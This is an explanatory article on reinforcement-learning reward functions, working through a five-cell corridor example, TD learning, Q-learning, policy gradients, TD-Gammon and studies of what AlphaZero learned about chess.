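# Reward functions in reinforcement learning: how the scoring of states shapes learned values, policies and goals

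## What is a reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total numerical score. The score for each step is the reward, and the rule that assigns it is the reward function. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play backgammon and Go, simulated robots that walk, and large language models. In supervised learning, a person supplies examples with the right answers, whereas a reinforcement learner finds out only how well its action scored, not what it should have done. The reward function is therefore the designer's main means of setting the task.

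### The agent and its environment

Most of the field's definitions follow a textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose second edition appeared in 2018. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* they call the learner and decision-maker the agent, and everything it interacts with the environment. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action; one step later it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and finds itself in a new state. A run of experience looks like this:

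S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

The agent picks its actions using a rule called its policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. A policy can be a simple lookup table or a large neural network.

Sutton and Barto treat anything an agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. For a robot, this includes its motors and sensors, and also the computation of its reward, even when that takes place inside the robot's body. The agent may know exactly how the reward is computed, but it cannot change the computation at will, because the reward defines the task it faces. This is an assumption of the model, and a real machine might be able to change how its reward is computed.

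A state must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, a requirement known as the Markov property. In chess, for example, a state includes more than a photograph of the board would show. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, listed what else a position must include: whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects castling), the last move (which affects *en passant* captures), and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move (which affects the fifty-move draw). With those items included, a program doesn't need to know how the game reached that position. Shannon left out the draw by repetition for simplicity. That rule would require the program to keep a record of earlier positions as well.

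When the states have the Markov property, this setup is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to each next state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ, explained below. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the states, actions and probabilities come with the environment, but someone has to design the reward.

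Markov decision processes are older than reinforcement learning, the field that now uses them most. Richard Bellman introduced them in 1957 in work on controlling systems over time, and in 1960 Ronald Howard devised policy iteration, a standard method for solving them. In the late 1980s, Sutton and Barto were among those who combined this mathematics with the study of trial-and-error learning.

### Return and discounting

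The agent's objective is the total reward over time. The name for this total is the return, and its usual definition is

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

where γ lies between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it counts γ times as much, and so on. Some tasks break up naturally into episodes, such as games or trips through a maze, each of which ends in a terminal state after which no more reward arrives. Others go on without limit, and there a plain sum could be infinite. Discounting cures this: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

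In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2025) explains that the discount factor γ keeps the sum of rewards finite and also encourages the agent to reach rewards sooner. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to get it and about 0.84 to one that needs 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction will end at the next step. At γ = 0, the agent values only the immediate reward.

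### Three ways to write the function

A reward function can take one, two or three arguments. R(s) scores a state, R(s, a) scores an action in a state, and R(s, a, s′) scores a transition, including the state the action led to. Many papers switch between these forms without saying so, which is often harmless.

A recycling robot from Sutton and Barto shows what separates the last two. The robot collects empty cans in an office and can search, wait or recharge. Suppose it starts a search with a low battery. With probability β the battery holds out, and the robot earns one point per can, r_search points on average. With probability 1 − β the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. R(s, a, s′) keeps the two outcomes apart, while R(s, a) can hold only their average:

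R(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · R(s, a, s′) = β · r_search − 3(1 − β)

If β is 0.8 and a search brings in two cans, the average is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.

An agent that maximises expected return loses nothing by this averaging, because every policy has the same expected return either way. The difference matters when the environment changes. If a worse battery lowers β to 0.5, the three-argument rewards still hold, but R(s, a) has to be recalculated and falls from 1 to −0.5.

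R(s) is more limited. Two actions that lead to the same state receive the same reward, so R(s) cannot penalize effort unless the designer adds the last action to the state. R(s) also doesn't specify whether the agent receives the reward on entering a state or on leaving it. If the agent receives it on leaving, it never gets a terminal state's reward, because the episode ends first. If it receives the reward on entering, it gets the terminal state's reward once. None of the three forms depends on anything earlier than a single step, which is a problem for some goals.

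### Three rewards written by hand

A handcrafted reward is one that a person writes as explicit rules or code, as opposed to a reward model, which a system learns from data such as people's judgements. Board games have the simplest kind:

R(s, a, s′) = +1 if s′ is a win, −1 if s′ is a loss, 0 for a draw or an unfinished game

Even scoring wins, draws and losses involves a choice. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, Sutton and Barto describe a tic-tac-toe player that gets 1 for a win and 0 for a draw or a loss. This player should give up a guaranteed draw for any chance of winning. Under the +1, 0, −1 scheme, it should do so only if it is more likely to win than to lose.

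The second example is a balancing task. A pole stands hinged on a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole up. In the version that Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documents (Gymnasium is a software library of simulated tasks for reinforcement learning), the agent fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre. One available reward is a penalty for failing:

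R(s, a, s′) = −1 if s′ is a failure, 0 otherwise

The library's default reward is instead +1 for every step. Both rewards seem to favor long balancing, but the penalty does so only with discounting. If the pole falls on the K-th step from now, the return is −γ^(K−1). At γ = 0.9 that is −1 for a fall on the next step and about −0.39 for a fall on the tenth, so a later fall is better. At γ = 1 the return is −1 whenever the pole falls, so the agent has no reason to delay a fall unless it can avoid falling altogether. An exercise in Sutton and Barto makes a similar point. A robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, without discounting, and it doesn't improve because a slow escape earns the same return as a fast one. Elsewhere they mention the common remedy, a reward of −1 for every step in the maze.

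The third example has several parts. Gymnasium's *Walker2D* is a simulated pair of legs with a torso, confined to a plane, and the agent sets the torque at six joints. With the default weights, the reward at each step while the walker stays upright is

R(s, a, s′) = 1 + (x′ − x)/Δt − 0.001 · ‖a‖²

The 1 is a survival bonus, which the walker receives while its torso stays between 0.8 and 2.0 metres high and leans by no more than one radian. The middle term is forward speed, where x and x′ are the horizontal positions before and after the action and Δt is 0.008 seconds. The last term is a penalty for effort, equal to the sum of the six squared torques times a small weight. Because the formula depends on both positions and the action, it is a reward on transitions.

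The weights determine what the sum favours. No torque can exceed 1 in size, so the effort penalty is never more than 0.006 per step, while a speed of one metre per second adds a full point. Standing still yields almost 1 per step, or close to 1,000 over a full episode of 1,000 steps, which is as much as the speed term would add if the walker moved at one metre per second throughout. Handwritten code can also contain mistakes. According to Gymnasium, the program gave the survival bonus even on steps when the walker failed the test for being upright, until version 5 of the environment. By default the first such step ends the episode, so the error added at most one point per episode. Yu and colleagues use this walker as their example of manual reward engineering, and warn that turning a vague aim into an exact formula is costly and risky.

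### Reward, value and evaluation

A reward is the score for the present step. A value is a prediction of the return, the discounted total of the scores still to come. The value of a state s under a policy π is the expected return for an agent that starts in s and follows π from there:

v_π(s) = E_π[ G_t | S_t = s ]

Sutton and Barto write that "without rewards there could be no values", but an agent should base its choices on values, because a state with a low reward may lead to states with high rewards.

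A state's value can be higher or lower than its reward. Sutton and Barto give the example of a grid of 25 squares. Any move out of square A earns a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the bottom edge, any move out of square B earns 5 and takes it nearer the middle, and bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. For an agent that moves at random, with γ = 0.9, the value of A is 8.8, which is less than its reward because the agent will probably bump into the edge soon afterwards. The value of B is 5.3, slightly more than its reward, because the agent has a fair chance of reaching A or B again from the middle. A different policy would change both values but not the rewards.

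A handcrafted evaluation function is easy to mistake for a reward, since both are formulas that a person writes to score states. Shannon proposed one for chess that compares the two sides feature by feature and adds up the weighted differences:

f = Σ wᵢ · (nᵢ − nᵢ′)

Here nᵢ is White's count of feature i, nᵢ′ is Black's count, and wᵢ is the feature's weight. A queen has weight 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1. The king has weight 200, more than all the other pieces together, so checkmate outweighs any gain in material. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts 0.5 from its side's total, and each legal move adds 0.1. With perfect play every position is a win, a draw or a loss, so an exact function would take only the values +1, 0 and −1. Shannon estimated that a machine examining one line of play per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to work out its first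 move this way, so he used the formula to guess the result. He called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 a rough estimate, and warned that the sum means little in the middle of an exchange, when White may be a queen ahead for only one move.

Suppose White is a queen up halfway through a game and the two sides are otherwise equal. The reward is 0 because the game is not over. The value to White might be close to 1 if a master is playing White and much lower if a beginner is. Shannon's formula gives 9 in both cases. An agent that received this piece count as its reward would have a goal other than winning, and Sutton and Barto warn that it might find ways to capture pieces even if doing so lost the game. They advise designers to put knowledge about good play into the starting policy or value estimates, and to reserve the reward for what they want the agent to achieve.

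The distinction between reward and value blurs a little in a famous early checkers program. Samuel (1959), writing in the *IBM Journal*, described how it looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting boards with a polynomial, a weighted sum of features. The leading feature was the advantage in pieces, with kings and ordinary men weighted three to two. Samuel was clear that this was a substitute, since a program that could look far enough ahead would need to check only whether it was still in the game. But Samuel also noted that reversing the sign of the piece term would make the program play "give-away" checkers, and that learning would only make it better at giving pieces away. Although the term began as a guess at value, its sign helped to define the task, and Samuel described it as one of the instructions that the experimenter has to fix. Whether a number acts as a reward or a value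 depends on its role in learning, which isn't always clear from the formula.

### A corridor of five cells

A very small MDP can illustrate these definitions. Five cells lie in a row. The agent starts in one of the three middle cells and moves one cell left or right at each step. Its moves never fail. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for entering | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
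| Ends the episode? | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

The reward for a transition, R(s, a, s′), is 10 if s′ is cell 5, 2 if s′ is cell 1, and 0 otherwise. Since each move has only one possible outcome, the reward can also be written using only the state and action: R(4, right) = 10, R(2, left) = 2, and every other move from the middle cells scores 0.

In cell 3, both moves give no reward, so an agent that considered only the next reward would have no preference. In cell 2, the same agent would step left for the reward of 2, although it could reach the 10 in three steps by going right. Whether the larger reward is worth the delay depends on the discount, and the agent needs values for the cells in between to decide.

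## How does an agent turn rewards into values and a policy?

In the corridor, the value of cell 3 depends on the values of cells 2 and 4, which in turn depend on the value of cell 3. These dependencies form a set of simultaneous equations, named after Richard Bellman, and the corridor is small enough that we can solve them by hand.

### The Bellman equations

The return from now on is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step on:

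G_t = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}

Averaging both sides over everything that might happen gives the Bellman equation for a policy π:

v_π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γv_π(s′)]

The value of a state s is a weighted average over the transitions that might come next. Each transition contributes its reward plus the discounted value of the new state, weighted by the probability that the policy chooses the action and that the action leads to that state. Terminal states have a value of 0.

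For an agent that moves left or right at random, the corridor gives three equations:

v(2) = ½ · 2 + ½ · 0.9 · v(3)

v(3) = ½ · 0.9 · v(2) + ½ · 0.9 · v(4)

v(4) = ½ · 0.9 · v(3) + ½ · 10

Their only solution is about 3.04 for cell 2, 4.54 for cell 3 and 7.04 for cell 4.

A better policy has higher values. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state, and every finite MDP has at least one such policy. To find its values, one replaces the average over actions with a maximum:

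v\*(s) = max_a Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γv\*(s′)]

From cell 4, moving right gives 10 at once. Moving left can't do better, because a 10 that comes later is worth less, so cell 4 is worth 10. From cell 3, moving right gives no reward but leads to cell 4, so it is worth 0.9 · 10 = 9. From cell 2, moving left gives 2 and moving right is worth 0.9 · 9 = 8.1. The optimal policy is to go right from every cell.

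An agent with these values needs to look only one step ahead. In cell 2 it compares 2 with 0.9 · 9, and the 9 already reflects the reward two moves further on.

### Changing only the scoring

Changing the rewards can change the policy even if the corridor and the moves stay the same. Suppose every move that does not end the episode now gives a reward of −4. The step into cell 5 ends the episode, so cell 4 is still worth 10, but cell 3 is worth only −4 + 0.9 · 10 = 5. Going right from cell 2 is worth −4 + 0.9 · 5 = 0.5, so the agent goes left for the reward of 2.

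A lower discount factor can have the same effect. With no penalty and γ at 0.4, cell 3 is worth 4 and going right from cell 2 is worth 1.6, which is again less than 2.

| Scoring | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Best move from cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, γ = 0.9 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | Right |
| Cost of 4 per non-final move, γ = 0.9 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Left |
| No cost, γ = 0.4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | Left |

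In all three cases the agent goes right from cells 3 and 4, so an observer who watched only those starts would notice no difference. The agent's move from cell 2 changes abruptly. Without a penalty, going right from there is worth 10γ², and the agent turns left once γ drops below about 0.447. With γ at 0.9, it turns left once the penalty passes about 3.2. A penalty of 3 lowers the values of cells 2 and 3 considerably but doesn't change any move.

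The discount factor can also decide which of two rewards an agent goes for, because it limits how far away a reward can be and still affect a choice. In a longer corridor, an agent with γ = 0.9 would pass up a reward of 2 on the next step for one of 10 that was at most 16 steps away. With γ = 0.99, it would walk up to 161 steps for the larger reward.

### Learning values from experience

To solve the equations, an agent needs to know the transition probabilities and the rewards, which it usually doesn't at the start. There must also be few enough states to work through one by one. Backgammon has over 10²⁰ states, according to *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995).

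Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, estimates the values from experience instead. After each move from s to s′ with reward r, the agent adjusts its estimate V(s):

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error. It is the gap between the old estimate for s and a slightly better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The learning rate α is the fraction of this gap that the agent closes in one update.

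Suppose all the estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, and the agent repeatedly walks from cell 3 to cell 4 to cell 5. In the first episode, the move from 3 to 4 earns nothing and leads to a cell with an estimate of 0, so the error is 0 and V(3) stays at 0. The move into cell 5 earns 10, so the error is 10 and V(4) rises to 5. In the second episode, the move from 3 to 4 still earns nothing, but cell 4 now has an estimate of 5, so the error is 0.9 · 5 = 4.5 and V(3) rises to 2.25. The move into cell 5 then raises V(4) to 7.5.

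| After episode | V(3) | V(4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| Limit | 9 | 10 |

The effect of the reward spreads backwards by one cell per episode. If the walks began in cell 2, its estimate would first change in the third episode. (If every reward were 0, no estimate would ever change.)

TD learning is one way to handle the credit assignment problem, which Tesauro describes as the problem of dividing credit and blame for a delayed reward among the many steps that led to it. TD learning only has to move each estimate closer to the next one, so it never has to trace a win back to the moves that caused it.

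Passing value back one step per episode is slow if the reward comes hundreds of moves later. A more general version, TD(λ), also corrects the estimates for earlier states in the episode, multiplying the correction by γλ for each step back. With λ = 1, the first entry into cell 5 would raise V(3) to 4.5. With λ = 0.5 it would raise V(3) to 2.25, and λ = 0 gives the simple rule above.

At λ = 1 the agent in effect learns from complete returns, as Monte Carlo methods do, and this can produce different values than the simple TD rule would from the same experience. Suppose an agent has passed through state B in eight episodes, six of which ended with a reward of 1 and two with 0. It has visited state A only once, on the way to B, in one of the episodes that ended with 0. Without discounting, a Monte Carlo method gives A a value of 0, the return from that one visit. But if the agent applies the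 simple TD rule to these eight episodes repeatedly until the estimates settle, A gets the same value as B, 0.75, because A led to B. If the states have the Markov property, 0.75 is likely to be the better prediction. So an agent's learned values depend on its learning method as well as on the rewards, at least while data are scarce.

### Q-learning

State values are enough to choose a move only if the agent can predict where each move will take it. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, removes this requirement by learning a value for each action in each state. Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the update is

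Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The reward enters here just as it does in TD learning, as one term of the error. In the corridor the values converge to these:

| Cell | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 9 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 10 |

The finished policy picks the larger number in each row, without using the reward function. If someone removed the 10 from cell 5 after training and switched off learning, the agent would keep walking there. If learning stayed on, with α at 0.5, the first unrewarded visit would leave moving right from cell 4 with a value of 5. The next time the agent reached cell 4, it would turn back, because the table would still contain an outdated 8.1 for moving left.

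During training the agent needs to sometimes try actions other than the one with the highest learned value. Suppose all the values start at 0 and its first move from cell 2 is to the left. That gives the left move a value of 1, and an agent that always took the highest-valued action would go left from cell 2 forever, even after it had learned the way from cell 3 to the reward of 10. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the highest-valued one. Q-learning with a table converges to the optimal values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way.

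Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, replaces the maximum in the update with the value of the action the agent actually takes next. The two methods can therefore learn different policies from the same rewards. In a standard test, an agent crosses a grid from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping over the edge gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. With ε fixed at 0.1, Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs right along the edge, so the agent's random moves occasionally send it over. Sarsa takes the random moves into account and learns a longer path away from the edge, which earns more reward during training. If ε gradually falls to 0, both methods arrive at the shortest path.

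Q-learning can also systematically overestimate values. If several actions are all worth 0 but their estimates are noisy, the highest estimate will usually be above 0, and Q-learning uses the highest estimate. This bias does not come from the reward function. For large problems, a neural network has to replace the table, and Murphy warns that Q-learning may then fail to converge.

### Policy gradients

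Instead of deriving a policy from values, a program can adjust the policy itself. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, which may be the weights of a neural network. In 1992 Ronald Williams published a method with the name REINFORCE, in which the agent plays out an episode and then updates the parameters for each action it took:

θ ← θ + α · G_t · ∇_θ log π(A_t | S_t)

The gradient ∇_θ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes the action the agent took more likely. The return G_t multiplies this gradient, so the rewards determine how far the parameters move in that direction.

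Suppose the agent in cell 2 is equally likely to go left or right, and already goes right from cells 3 and 4. It stores a preference for each move, starting at 0, and converts the preferences into probabilities with the softmax function, π(a) = e^H(a) / Σ e^H(b), where H(a) is the preference for action a. With α = 0.1, if the agent goes left, the return is 2, so the preference for left rises by 0.1 · 2 · 0.5 = 0.1 and the preference for right drops by the same amount. The probability of going left rises from 50% to about 55%, although left is the worse move. If the agent goes right, the return is 8.1 and the preference for right rises by 0.405. The policy improves only because moves to the right have the larger effect on average.

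A baseline makes this less erratic. The program subtracts a number b from the return before multiplying:

θ ← θ + α · (G_t − b) · ∇_θ log π(A_t | S_t)

Let b be 5. A move to the left now counts as −3 and raises the preference for right by 0.15, while a move to the right counts as 3.1 and raises it by 0.155. The average change is 0.1525 with or without the baseline, but without it each update is either +0.405 or −0.1. The baseline can differ between states, and it leaves the average update unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the action.

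The value of the state is a good baseline, and the program can learn it by TD learning. Murphy calls methods of this type actor-critic, where the actor is the policy and the critic is the learned value function. Many of them also replace the full return with r + γV(s′), which makes the multiplier the temporal-difference error. After the first two episodes in the table of TD estimates above, V(3) is 2.25 and V(4) is 7.5. The next step from cell 3 to cell 4 then has an error of 0.9 · 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5, so the actor becomes more likely to take that step, although it earned no reward. The drawback is that mistakes in the critic lead to mistakes in the policy.

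After training, the designer can delete both the critic and the reward function, and the policy will run as before, because the reward now affects it only through the learned parameters. The update rule does not determine whether a network trained this way also represents reward as something to pursue.

One advantage of policy gradient methods, according to Murphy, is that for many common types of policy they provably converge to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve. Another is that they suit continuous actions, such as the walker's joint torques, where searching for the highest Q-value would be awkward. Their main weakness is noise, which can make learning slow. Most of the algorithms that Murphy lists for training language models with rewards, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), are policy gradient methods.

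### Planning with a model

A model here is a description of the environment's transitions and rewards. An agent that has one can work out the consequences of its actions before taking them. An agent without a model can learn both the transitions and the rewards from experience. Murphy notes that this is attractive when real interactions are expensive, since the other methods may need many of them.

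Value iteration is a simple planning method. It starts with a value of 0 for every state and applies the Bellman equation for optimal values to all the states at once, in repeated sweeps. For cells 2, 3 and 4 of the corridor, the first sweep gives 2, 0 and 10, the second gives 2, 9 and 10, and the third gives the correct values of 8.1, 9 and 10. The reward spreads backwards as in TD learning, but this happens before the agent takes any steps.

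An agent that plans in advance and stores the resulting policy no longer needs the reward, but one that plans afresh before every move uses the rewards in its model each time. Changing the 10 in that model to 0 would change the agent's behaviour at once, without new training. The three cells would be worth 2, 1.8 and 1.62, and the agent would go left from all of them. But if cell 5 itself stopped giving a reward and nobody updated the model, the planner would still walk there, as the Q-learner does.

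In games such as chess, a program can't search all the way to the end, so it combines planning with learned values. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) describes how AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play chess, Go and shogi, chooses a move. For any position, a neural network outputs a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. The program simulates many continuations, using the probabilities to decide which moves to try first. When a simulation stops before the end of the game, the program uses the network's value in place of the result to update its assessment of the moves that led there. It uses the actual reward only when a simulation reaches the end. After the simulations, it plays the move it explored most.

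### TD-Gammon

In chess and backgammon, the reward arrives only once per game, but playing well requires judging thousands of unfinished positions. TD-Gammon was the first striking evidence that a program could learn this judgement from results alone. Tesauro built it around a neural network that took a description of the board and output an estimate for each of the four possible outcomes: a normal win or a gammon, for White or for Black. A gammon, which counts double, is a win before the loser has taken any checkers off the board.

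The network chose the moves for both sides. At each turn it scored every position that the player could reach, and the program played the move with the best expected outcome. After each move, the TD(λ) rule adjusted the network's weights w:

w_{t+1} − w_t = α(Y_{t+1} − Y_t) · Σ_{k=1}^{t} λ^(t−k) ∇_w Y_k

Here Y_t is the network's output for the position at time t. There is no reward term because every reward before the end of the game is 0. Information about winning entered the training only at the end, when the actual outcome z replaced Y_{t+1}.

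The network's weights started out random, so it played randomly at first. Early games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game between people. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned basic tactics such as hitting exposed enemy checkers and not leaving its own exposed. Tesauro found that a simple weighted sum of the board inputs could express these tactics. Later, the network's evaluations came to depend on context. For example, holding a certain point on the board is useful early in the game but becomes a liability once the other checkers are home.

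The best network that received only the raw board (the number of checkers at each location) had 40 hidden units and trained on 200,000 games. It reached a strong intermediate level, about equal to Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on games by human experts. Neurogammon also used handcrafted features, such as measures of the strength of a blockade. When Tesauro gave the same features to TD-Gammon, it overtook every earlier program. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against top players. From version 2.0 on, the program also looked two moves ahead. Version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Human knowledge therefore contributed to the near-champion versions, but through the description of the board, not through the reward.

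Tesauro reports that TD-Gammon's values were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the differences that often decide master-level choices. The program could still choose well because a policy only needs the values to be in the right order, and the positions it compared on any one turn were very similar, with similar errors in their values. In some cases it ranked moves better than experts did. For three opening rolls, nearly all experts had for 30 years moved a checker to a spot where the opponent could hit it. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, and within a few years tournament players had almost entirely switched to it.

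Tesauro was cautious about extending the method to chess. The dice in backgammon make a program explore varied positions, and without them self-play might get stuck in a narrow set of games. AlphaZero's developers added random noise to its move probabilities during training to prevent this.

### What AlphaZero learned about chess

AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and random weights, and it never saw a human game. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) followed its network through a million training steps. The network's value output learns to predict the final result, +1, 0 or −1. Its move probabilities learn to match the moves that the search prefers, and the search depends on the value output. Although the network also learned from the search, game results were its only outside information about what counts as good. In 80% of the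 training games, the program could resign if its expected score fell to 5% or less, so the learned value also decided some of the results it then learned from.

Nobody gave the network any piece values. To see whether it had developed them, McGrath and colleagues took 100,000 positions and looked for the weights that best predicted the network's value output from the difference in piece counts alone:

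v ≈ tanh(w · d + b)

Here d lists how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the player has than the opponent, w holds one weight for each type, and b is a constant. The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights came close to the piece values in beginners' textbooks.

Tomašev and colleagues had used a similar formula but fitted it to the results of 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself at one second per move, so their numbers describe what pieces were worth in those games, not what the network computes. They also trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants of chess. One variant, Stalemate=win, changes only the scoring of ordinary chess, so that a player who stalemates the opponent wins instead of drawing. Another, Pawn-sideways, keeps the ordinary scoring but lets pawns move sideways as well.

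| | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's weights, 1950 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| AlphaZero, ordinary chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| AlphaZero, Stalemate=win | 1 | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| AlphaZero, Pawn-sideways | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The weights for ordinary chess are close to those Shannon set by hand. In Stalemate=win, every other piece is worth a little less relative to a pawn. This may be because an extra pawn matters more when some drawn endgames become wins, but the differences are small, and Tomašev and colleagues treat the two sets of values as similar. The change in Pawn-sideways is much larger, although the reward is the same as in ordinary chess, so a piece's value depends on what the pieces can do as well as on how the game is scored.

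To look for chess knowledge beyond piece counts, McGrath and colleagues used probes, simple formulas for predicting a human concept from the activity inside the network. The concepts included "king safety", "mobility" and whether the opponent threatens checkmate. Many came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a strong conventional chess program, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves. They trained the probes on positions from human games and tested them on different positions. As controls, they tried to predict the concepts directly from the board input and to predict random numbers from the network's activity.

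Many concepts became much easier to predict as training went on. From 64,000 steps onwards, probes of activity in the middle of the network accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Material began to influence the value output at around 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik came to a similar view after looking at samples of games between successive versions, before he had seen these measurements. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of material, the one at 32,000 had a solid grasp, and the one at 64,000 was better mainly at judging the safety of the king.

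In 12 extreme cases, the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was far too favourable to White, and in all of them White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches until an exchange of pieces is over, so its formula doesn't have to account for a queen that is about to be taken. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for such captures. The evaluation a network learns is therefore partly adapted to the search that uses it.

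McGrath and colleagues found that some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to predict at any stage. A successful probe shows that information about a concept is present in the network, but not that the network uses it, and they acknowledge that a probe may pick up something that merely goes along with the concept. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) represented concepts as directions in the network's internal activity and pushed the activity in those directions. For concepts with accurate directions, this improved AlphaZero's choice of moves on puzzles about the same strategic theme, which is somewhat stronger evidence that the network uses those concepts.

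Schut and colleagues also searched for concepts that human players might not have. They kept only directions that carried information specific to AlphaZero's own games, as opposed to human games, and that they could teach to another network. Then they tested whether four grandmasters could learn the concepts. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The share of answers that matched AlphaZero's move rose for all four:

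| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero's plan was to advance a pawn in front of its own king to gain space, which the grandmaster called "not natural". The study was small, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and there was no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's analysis, so some of the improvement may be due to practice or easier puzzles. Still, the grandmasters, who were among the strongest players in the world, found ideas worth learning in a network whose only reward was the result of the game.

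## What happens when the reward is removed or almost never arrives?

Suppose we remove the rewards of 10 for entering cell 5 of the corridor and 2 for entering cell 1, so that every reward is 0. The agent can go left or right from each of the three middle cells, which makes eight deterministic policies. All eight now have a return of 0 from every cell, even those that send the agent back and forth forever, so every policy is optimal.

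If every reward is 0, an agent whose value estimates all start at 0 never changes them, because every temporal-difference error is 0. REINFORCE multiplies each update by the return, so its updates are also 0.

In real programs, value estimates rarely start at exactly zero. If V(3) happens to start at 1 and V(4) at 2, a step from cell 3 to cell 4 has an error of 0.9 · 2 − 1 = 0.8, so V(3) rises even though there is nothing to gain in cell 4. With enough experience, all the estimates shrink to 0, the only solution of the Bellman equations when there are no rewards. Until then, the agent prefers moves that happened to start with high values.

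Sampling noise can also change a policy. With a return of 0 and the baseline of 5 used earlier, a move to the left counts as −5 and raises the preference for right by 0.25, while a move to the right raises the preference for left by the same amount. When both moves are equally likely, the average change is 0, but each update still shifts the policy in one direction. One training run might end with a policy that usually goes right, and the next with one that usually goes left. A neural network drifts in the same way, but an update for one state also changes its output for others.

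### A lock with 20 choices

A reward that almost never arrives causes nearly the same problem. For example, a lock might open after 20 correct choices between left and right. On each try the agent makes all 20 choices, and it gets a reward of 1 if all are correct and 0 otherwise. Random play succeeds once in 2²⁰ tries, or about once in a million. After 10,000 tries, there is a 99% chance that the agent has never been rewarded and has learned only what it would from a lock that never opens.

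An agent usually needs many more tries after its first success to learn the combination. A Q-learning agent that remembers its choices so far, starts with estimates of 0 and breaks ties at random learns from that success only that the last choice was good. To pass this value back one step, it has to get the first 19 choices right again by luck, which takes about another 524,000 tries. The step before that takes about 262,000, and learning the whole combination takes about 2.1 million in total. A policy gradient method makes all 20 correct choices more likely at once, but only slightly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, one success raises the probability of each correct choice from 50% to 52.5%, and the chance of opening the lock to about 1 in 400,000. An agent can save much of this extra time by storing the successful try and learning from it repeatedly, but it still has to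 wait for the first success.

A dense reward removes this problem. If the lock gave a point for each correct choice, an agent could work out the combination from a single try by switching each choice that earned nothing to the other option. But the reward's designer would need a way to check each choice separately.

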